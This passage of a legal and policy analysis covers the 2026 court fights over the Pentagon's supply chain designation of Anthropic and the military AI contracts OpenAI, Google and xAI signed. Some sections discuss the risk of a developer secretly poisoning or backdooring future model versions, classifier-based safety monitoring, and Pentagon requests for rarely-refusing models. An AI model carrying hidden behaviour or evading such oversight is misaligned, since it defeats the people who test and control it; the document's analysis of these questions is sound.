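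Civilian agencies had started cutting off Anthropic earlier, according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On February 27, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was "terminating all use of Anthropic products." State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to authorize Claude. Over the following week, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models, the Department of Homeland Security moved to block them with its firewall, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders. Veterans Affairs, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission also removed or suspended at least some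 access.

None of these agencies had documented a supply chain problem with Claude. The health department announced that it would disable the model and then, on March 2, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." It apparently did not yet know which of its work relied on Claude.

One Anthropic partner moved its work for the FDA to a competing model, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Anthropic's own executives estimated that the company would lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026, if the measures stayed in force. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but by then a court had suspended most of the measures.

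### Two statutes with different definitions

Congress added section 3252 to the defense authorization act for 2011 after a Senate committee warned that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The Pentagon's first instructions under the law described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more broadly.

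| | Section 3252 (2011 defense act) | Section 4713 (2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise manipulating a product's design or operation |
| What the supplier is owed | No advance notice under the statute | Advance notice and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases |
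| What officials must do | Find in writing that exclusion is necessary and milder measures are not reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Make similar findings and notify Congress |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both definitions mention sabotage and malicious functions but differ mainly in the general words at the start and end. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, while "any person" and "manipulate" can be read to cover an ordinary supplier that openly changes how its product works. The 2018 act also has a wider reach because the heads of civilian agencies can use it.

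In return, the 2018 act gives the supplier more opportunity to defend itself than section 3252 does. Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government, presumably because Congress expected most targets to be foreign enemies without due process rights. Under the 2018 act, a supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion by petitioning the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

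### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

At the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the case went to Judge Rita Lin, who suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation in March. In August, she decided the California case without a trial because she found no dispute about the facts that mattered. Her ruling rests on three main grounds: retaliation for speech, denial of due process, and violation of section 3252.

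The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that the case involved only a contract, not speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had publicly discussed the proper limits on the government's use of AI, and a subject can be of public concern even when it comes up in contract talks.

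The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their orders. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation and two days after he had called the company an unacceptable national security threat. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, apparently attaching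 new contract language.

The government's lawyers drew the opposite conclusion from the email. They argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought the Pentagon was pursuing a private deal and a public punishment at the same time. The email is stronger evidence against the claim that Anthropic was dangerous than it is for retaliation. A buyer might punish a supplier as a bargaining tactic without caring what the supplier says in public, but few officials would seek a new contract with a company they believed might sabotage a military operation.

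Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because a customer does not forbid others to trade with a supplier it has dropped. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

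**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had applied this principle to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation. The government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket, so secrecy was not a reason to deny a hearing.

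Lin interpreted section 3252 as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By the summer, the government's remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions of Claude before delivery. Its lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is a reasonable worry, because testers may miss a behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model. The only difference it could cite was its distrust of Anthropic, and Lin held that being difficult or critical does not make a supplier an adversary.

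The Pentagon had also skipped the law's internal checks. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, though the Pentagon had not amended the regulation. Hegseth did not discuss any milder measures in his written determination or his notices to Congress. One obvious option was to let the contracts end and accept Amodei's offer to help with the transition. The Pentagon argued that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Michael had not raised that problem in his memorandum, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors.

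Lin also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael wrote the justification by Monday. The reasons changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk of model updates.

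The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic and asked Lin to assume he had not meant it literally. She declined because he had told contractors to comply immediately and had never withdrawn the order.

Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims. The company had argued that the president had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that it had cited a few procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that he exceeded his constitutional authority. She also rejected one statutory claim against the health, commerce and veterans departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA, because the record did not show that they had taken final action. All the claims against four bodies that had taken no action, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, failed.

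Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another developer, lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and demand "all lawful uses" from anyone who wants its business. Lin granted an injunction because striking down the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the president's order. She refused to pause the injunction for even a week, since the government had operated under her March order for five months without identifying any harm.

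### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case, but agreed to hear arguments quickly. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

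On September 25, the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small news site, quotes the opinion and the dissent at length.

Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." This makes sense from a commander's point of view, because a model that refuses a lawful task during an operation causes the same problem whether its developer acted from malice or conscience.

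Katsas's definition is broad enough to apply to any leading AI company, because they all shape their models' behavior by training them to refuse some requests. The 2018 act still requires a significant risk and a finding that milder measures would not be enough. But the secretary largely makes these judgments, and courts review them with deference.

Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch." Katsas replied that the company influences Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a better argument than the one about shutting Claude off during an operation, because the Pentagon does depend on Anthropic for new versions. The Pentagon's own tests of each version should catch a model that openly refuses military tasks, though they might miss a hidden flaw. Its evidence that Anthropic would hide a flaw was weak,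 consisting mainly of the contract dispute and a question that an Anthropic executive had raised about a military operation.

The majority also accepted how Hegseth had treated milder measures. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. A full survey would have been slow, but the Pentagon could have considered intermediate options without one, such as barring Claude from weapons systems while allowing it for office work.

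Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The majority did not decide whether this was true, because it considered any error harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. Katsas reasoned that a company whose arguments had already been heard and rejected could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. He also rejected the constitutional due process claim, holding that the need for speed justified delaying the hearing until after the exclusion.

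This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, so asking him to reverse it was a poor substitute for a hearing beforehand. He also expected to keep using Claude for six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of urgency. In the Hesai case five weeks earlier, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference. Anthropic did get to respond afterward, which may distinguish the cases, but by then the Pentagon had committed itself in public and in court.

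Katsas also found no retaliation. He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 act does not cover what Anthropic did. The act lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it. Henderson therefore read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says in its summary, apparently by mistake, that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition.

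Henderson also wrote that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat." Under her reading, the Pentagon could still reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it could not use a security law to do so.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The two rulings conflict only slightly on the statutes. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, since that law has a narrower definition. A company can fall outside that definition and still meet the one in the 2018 act. Henderson's dissent shows that the 2018 act does not have to be read so broadly, but Lin's ruling does not decide whether it should be.

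The constitutional disagreement is more serious because the courts in San Francisco and Washington were applying the same First and Fifth Amendments. Both designations also relied on Michael's memorandum. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and that nothing justified acting without notice, whereas Katsas found that the refusal to sign was the cause and that speed was necessary.

The best evidence for Katsas on motive is the ultimatum of February 24, in which Hegseth tied the designation to a contract term and did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. Government lawyers later said that Anthropic might alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation. But an argument lawyers made in the summer is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

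However, the refusal does not explain why Michael listed hostile press coverage as increasing the risk, or why the president barred Claude from the housing finance agency. It also does not explain the boycott of private business. Lin had to judge all of these measures together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. The refusal probably caused the break with Anthropic, and anger at the company's public criticism probably made the punishment much harsher. On that view, Lin was right about the president's and Hegseth's orders, but the motive for the designations is less clear.

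### Replies to the rulings

Most outside groups that filed briefs supported Anthropic. They included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, backed the company's request for emergency relief in Washington in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). In California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026) cited *Backpage v. Dart*, a 2015 appeals decision against a sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving a website. Hegseth's boycott closely resembles that case, since both officials tried to harm a speaker by threatening its business partners.

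Trade associations were more concerned about their own members. They told Lin that the measures had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray," and that other contractors feared similar treatment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. These associations represent companies that sell to the government and would benefit from a narrower law. But some of those companies compete with Anthropic and could gain from its exclusion, which makes their support more telling.

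Because of this uncertainty, contractors may apply the ban beyond its legal limits. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require contractors to stop using them for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a cautious contractor might do so anyway, because keeping Claude out of every military project could cost more than replacing it everywhere. Hegseth's boycott could then partly take effect without legal force.

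The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, said it had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In addition to the Pentagon's argument about democratic control of the military, it argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The majority's reading of "manipulate" closely matches this argument. The argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to avoid depending on any one developer, or to refuse terms it finds unworkable, but it is less clear why it needs a national security finding to do either.

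Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Katsas could answer that judges normally start with the ordinary meaning of a statute, and that Congress chose broader terms in 2018 than it had used in section 3252. The second point is probably his best textual argument. Henderson's best reply is that the acts listed beside "manipulate" are mostly things a supplier would hide.

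### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

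As of November 20, the full court appears not to have decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict over constitutional rights make this case a stronger candidate than most. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

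The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August decision. Bot Mutiny noted that the magazine WIRED expected both disputes to last for years. The designation under the 2018 act stays in place until a higher court intervenes.

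### What the courts could review

Neither court had to find out how the Pentagon uses Claude. Anthropic's injuries were a damaged reputation, lost business and the lack of a hearing, and a judge can address all of these without reading any prompts. The administrative record in California, more than 1,500 pages long, revealed emails, removal orders and Michael's memorandum, which the public would probably not have seen otherwise. But Lin's long account of the record includes no example of a military prompt or of Claude's answer. Nobody asked either court whether an agency may use a model to profile Americans from purchased data, or how much human judgment a strike requires.

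Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave those questions open. Anthropic would regain the right to compete for Pentagon contracts, but the Pentagon would not have to include Anthropic's usage policy in them and could give the same work to a developer that accepts all lawful uses. A court could examine the work itself only if a person harmed by it, or a developer that suspected a breach of its contract, learned enough to sue.

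## What AI companies promised and what they then agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on February 27, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the Pentagon had accepted limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which sounded like the limits it had just rejected from Anthropic. The part of the contract OpenAI has published mostly restates existing law and Pentagon policy, though an amendment three days later probably goes further. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted terms that appear looser.

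### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) summarizes the agreement's limits as three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract wording published with this summary lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," the standard Anthropic refused, with exceptions that are narrower than the red lines.

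The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." But the Pentagon writes that policy, and its current directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment," so the clause restates a rule the Pentagon can reinterpret or rewrite. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* pointed out that Altman's public promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" also stayed close to existing policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's ban.

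OpenAI says a later change in law or policy would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, called this interpretation highly non-standard. The published wording only partly supports it. The sentence about testing systems before deployment cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control has no date. If the Pentagon dropped its testing rules, OpenAI could argue fairly well that the old ones still applied, but it would have a much weaker case if the Pentagon relaxed its rules on human control.

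The original surveillance clause adds little to existing law. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other rules that already apply to it. It also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to permit monitoring under almost any constraint. The clause bars domestic police work except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws allow it.

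After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on March 2. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws," the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

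This amendment is the only published clause that plausibly binds the Pentagon beyond existing law. Profiling ten million residents from purchased location records would be deliberate monitoring in any ordinary sense, even if agency lawyers can argue that buying and analyzing the records without a warrant is legal. The Pentagon would find it awkward to deny that such profiling is deliberate monitoring after recording its understanding in a contract.

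Still, the amendment has gaps. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the opening phrase about applicable laws could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure leaves interpretation to the government. The word "intentionally" could also make compliance depend on how officials describe a task. For example, a search for a foreign suspect's contacts might produce files on thousands of Americans whom nobody had set out to watch.

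Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but he is right that the published wording does not define "surveillance."

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. No law stops the NSA from using a chatbot, so this would be a real limit if the contract includes it. OpenAI has not published such a clause, and Carson told The Intercept he did not believe it existed. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, promised to explain the terms more fully, then wrote that she was not obligated to share contract language.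 She also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze commercial data at scale, although one of its intelligence agencies had defended buying such data without a warrant. OpenAI and the Pentagon may therefore understand their contract differently.

### The technical safeguards OpenAI kept

OpenAI's defense relies heavily on technology. Its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, such as a drone's onboard computer. The company runs its own "safety stack," which it can update and which includes classifiers, separate programs that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop." The company says it will not supply a model without safety training. If OpenAI controls these measures, they could stop a prohibited use whatever the Pentagon's lawyers thought of it.

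The restriction to the cloud is probably the least useful one. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, but a guest post on Astral Codex Ten replied that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. It could also choose targets in a data center and send the coordinates to a weapon.

The classifiers could matter much more. Anthropic could not see prompts on classified networks, and its monitoring for Claude Gov could not block them, whereas OpenAI describes a system that could see and block prompts. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says Claude Gov also had classifiers that could refuse requests, but this conflicts with facts the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in August. OpenAI may therefore be right that its deal has stronger technical safeguards than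 Anthropic's had, even though its contractual limits are weaker.

The Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, and the published wording does not settle which prevails when a classifier blocks a lawful request. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January demand for models free of such constraints suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Altman told employees at a staff meeting that they "do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," which sounds as if the government would be tolerating the safeguards rather than following an agreement to obey them.

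A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has since produced more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with AI developers. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The amendment allows OpenAI engineers to work at combatant commands, which run military operations. It describes their job as helping staff use the system, and the unredacted text apparently gives them no power to block any use of it.

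Another released document calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract omits it. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the evidence is confusing. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the version containing the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released text was final, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

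OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman considers this a poor remedy, because the misuse would already have happened. Much of the reporting suggests that these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the government's main procurement rules, so a supplier has only the dispute rights it negotiated. Termination also might not end the use. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

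### Amodei's leaked post and the reaction at OpenAI

Amodei criticized the OpenAI deal in an internal post that leaked to the press on March 4. According to news reports, he called OpenAI's safeguards mostly "safety theater" and its public account "straight up lies." He also wrote that OpenAI had wanted to placate its employees, while Anthropic had wanted to prevent abuses.

His most specific claim was that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data." The phrase described the use of purchased data that worried Anthropic most. If this is accurate, either the March 2 amendment gave OpenAI what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic days earlier, or the Pentagon believes that a ban on "deliberate" monitoring still allows much of that analysis.

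The next day, Amodei apologized for the tone of the post. He said he had written it within hours of the president's order and the OpenAI announcement, and that it did not reflect his considered views. He did not say which claims he no longer believed. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the government's business, so his view of OpenAI's motives deserves little weight. But lawyers with no stake in the contract made similar criticisms of its wording.

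OpenAI defended the deal by saying that the military needs good AI models and that the conflict between the Pentagon and the developers had to calm down. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Altman later acknowledged that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

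OpenAI employee Leo Gao described the guardrails as "not really operative except as window dressing," according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Tillipman attributes the March 2 amendment, which contains the only published limit that seems to exceed existing law, to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review.

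### The terms Google, xAI and others accepted

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for its Grok model on classified systems by February 23, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It does not appear to have announced any exceptions.

Google followed in late April. Its contract is not public, and the known wording comes from reporting by the news site The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a passage stating that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either, "without appropriate human oversight and control." The passage covers target selection, which Anthropic's exception apparently did not. But "should not" states an expectation and probably creates no duty. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance,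 which would let the Pentagon conduct mass surveillance with appropriate supervision.

Under the same contract, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it has the opposite arrangement for its own safeguards. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google's deal lacked even the partial guarantee on surveillance in OpenAI's contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

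A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Under a general license, however, the Pentagon can choose new uses without asking, so a company can't review each one beforehand as it can a drone contest.

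On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. The published standard is "lawful operational use." Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one unnamed supplier said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Reflection develops open-weight models, so it may have no technical means of enforcing any limit.

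Congress has learned little more than the public. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether any had received contract language that the Pentagon denied Anthropic. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other suppliers' classified-network contracts. The Google and xAI documents it had received contained no oversight section, but this is weak evidence about the contracts it had not seen.

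The released papers give more detail on the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises, forecast the risks of future models, and help refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems." Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, said this close cooperation casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The cooperation does not prove that any company crossed its own red line, since an autonomous system could be an unarmed reconnaissance drone. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that developers who forecast the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest.

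### Protests at Google

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the classified deal before the company finalized it, and the total later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, publicly called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that his proposed framework for government contracts was never evaluated.

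A Google director also left in protest, as Collins reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over current military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

As far as is known, none of this changed the agreement. In 2018, a similar revolt led Google not to renew its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analyzing drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened staff, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize. A current researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Google could also point to the competitors that had signed similar terms, and to the punishment of the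 one that had not.

DeepMind staff in Britain are now seeking formal union recognition. On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. Google said it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. British law gives a recognized union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so recognition would not let staff veto a military contract, but it would make protests easier to organize.

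### How the companies rewrote their public promises

OpenAI and Google had removed broad military restrictions from their public policies before signing these deals. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic weakened a different promise, about when it would stop developing more powerful models.

| Change | Old promise | New promise | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons; no general military ban | Simpler rules, and some national security work fits the company's mission |
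| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No weapons, no technology mainly meant to injure people, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI during a global competition |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind a model's capabilities | Publish safety plans and regular risk reports; delay development only in narrower circumstances | A pause by one company would achieve little if competitors continued |

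Read literally, OpenAI's old ban would have stopped the military from using ChatGPT to defend its own networks, so there was a reasonable case for changing it. Google's change is harder to justify as a clarification, because the company dropped its list of things it would not build and committed instead to appropriate oversight. Google could have allowed more defense work and still excluded weapons.

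Anthropic's scaling policy mainly concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and does not govern what customers may do. The company released the revision on February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, but no public evidence connects the two. The revision does show that Anthropic, too, will weaken a safety commitment under competitive pressure.

Few people could have stopped these changes. OpenAI's nonprofit board could have intervened in principle, but the public learned of the new usage policy only when The Intercept noticed it. Google's employees and outside shareholders could complain, but its founders hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's rules required its board to approve changes to the scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The trustees could object but had no veto.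 In all three cases, members of the public had no legal right to enforce the old promise. Neither side can normally change a signed contract alone, so a limit written into one is harder to remove.

### Claude's constitution and government models

Training could also limit what a government does with a model, since refusals learned in training remain when the model runs on a classified network. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to explain how the model should behave and why. The constitution notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power too, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

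But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company says some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialized model, and Anthropic has not publicly specified which parts of the constitution apply to it. It is therefore unclear whether Claude would refuse to help a military officer with an illegitimate seizure of power, which is arguably when a refusal would matter most.

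Little else is public about how developers train government-specific models. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when handling classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as other Claude models. It did not publish the training rules or the test results. OpenAI has said it will not supply models without safety training, but that assurance does not specify how far the training differs from the public version's. A developer could publish its rules for when a government model should refuse requests, and these need not reveal any classified prompts. Outsiders could then compare these rules with the public ones, although only people with access to the model could test whether it followed them.

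### Refusing the contract or staying inside

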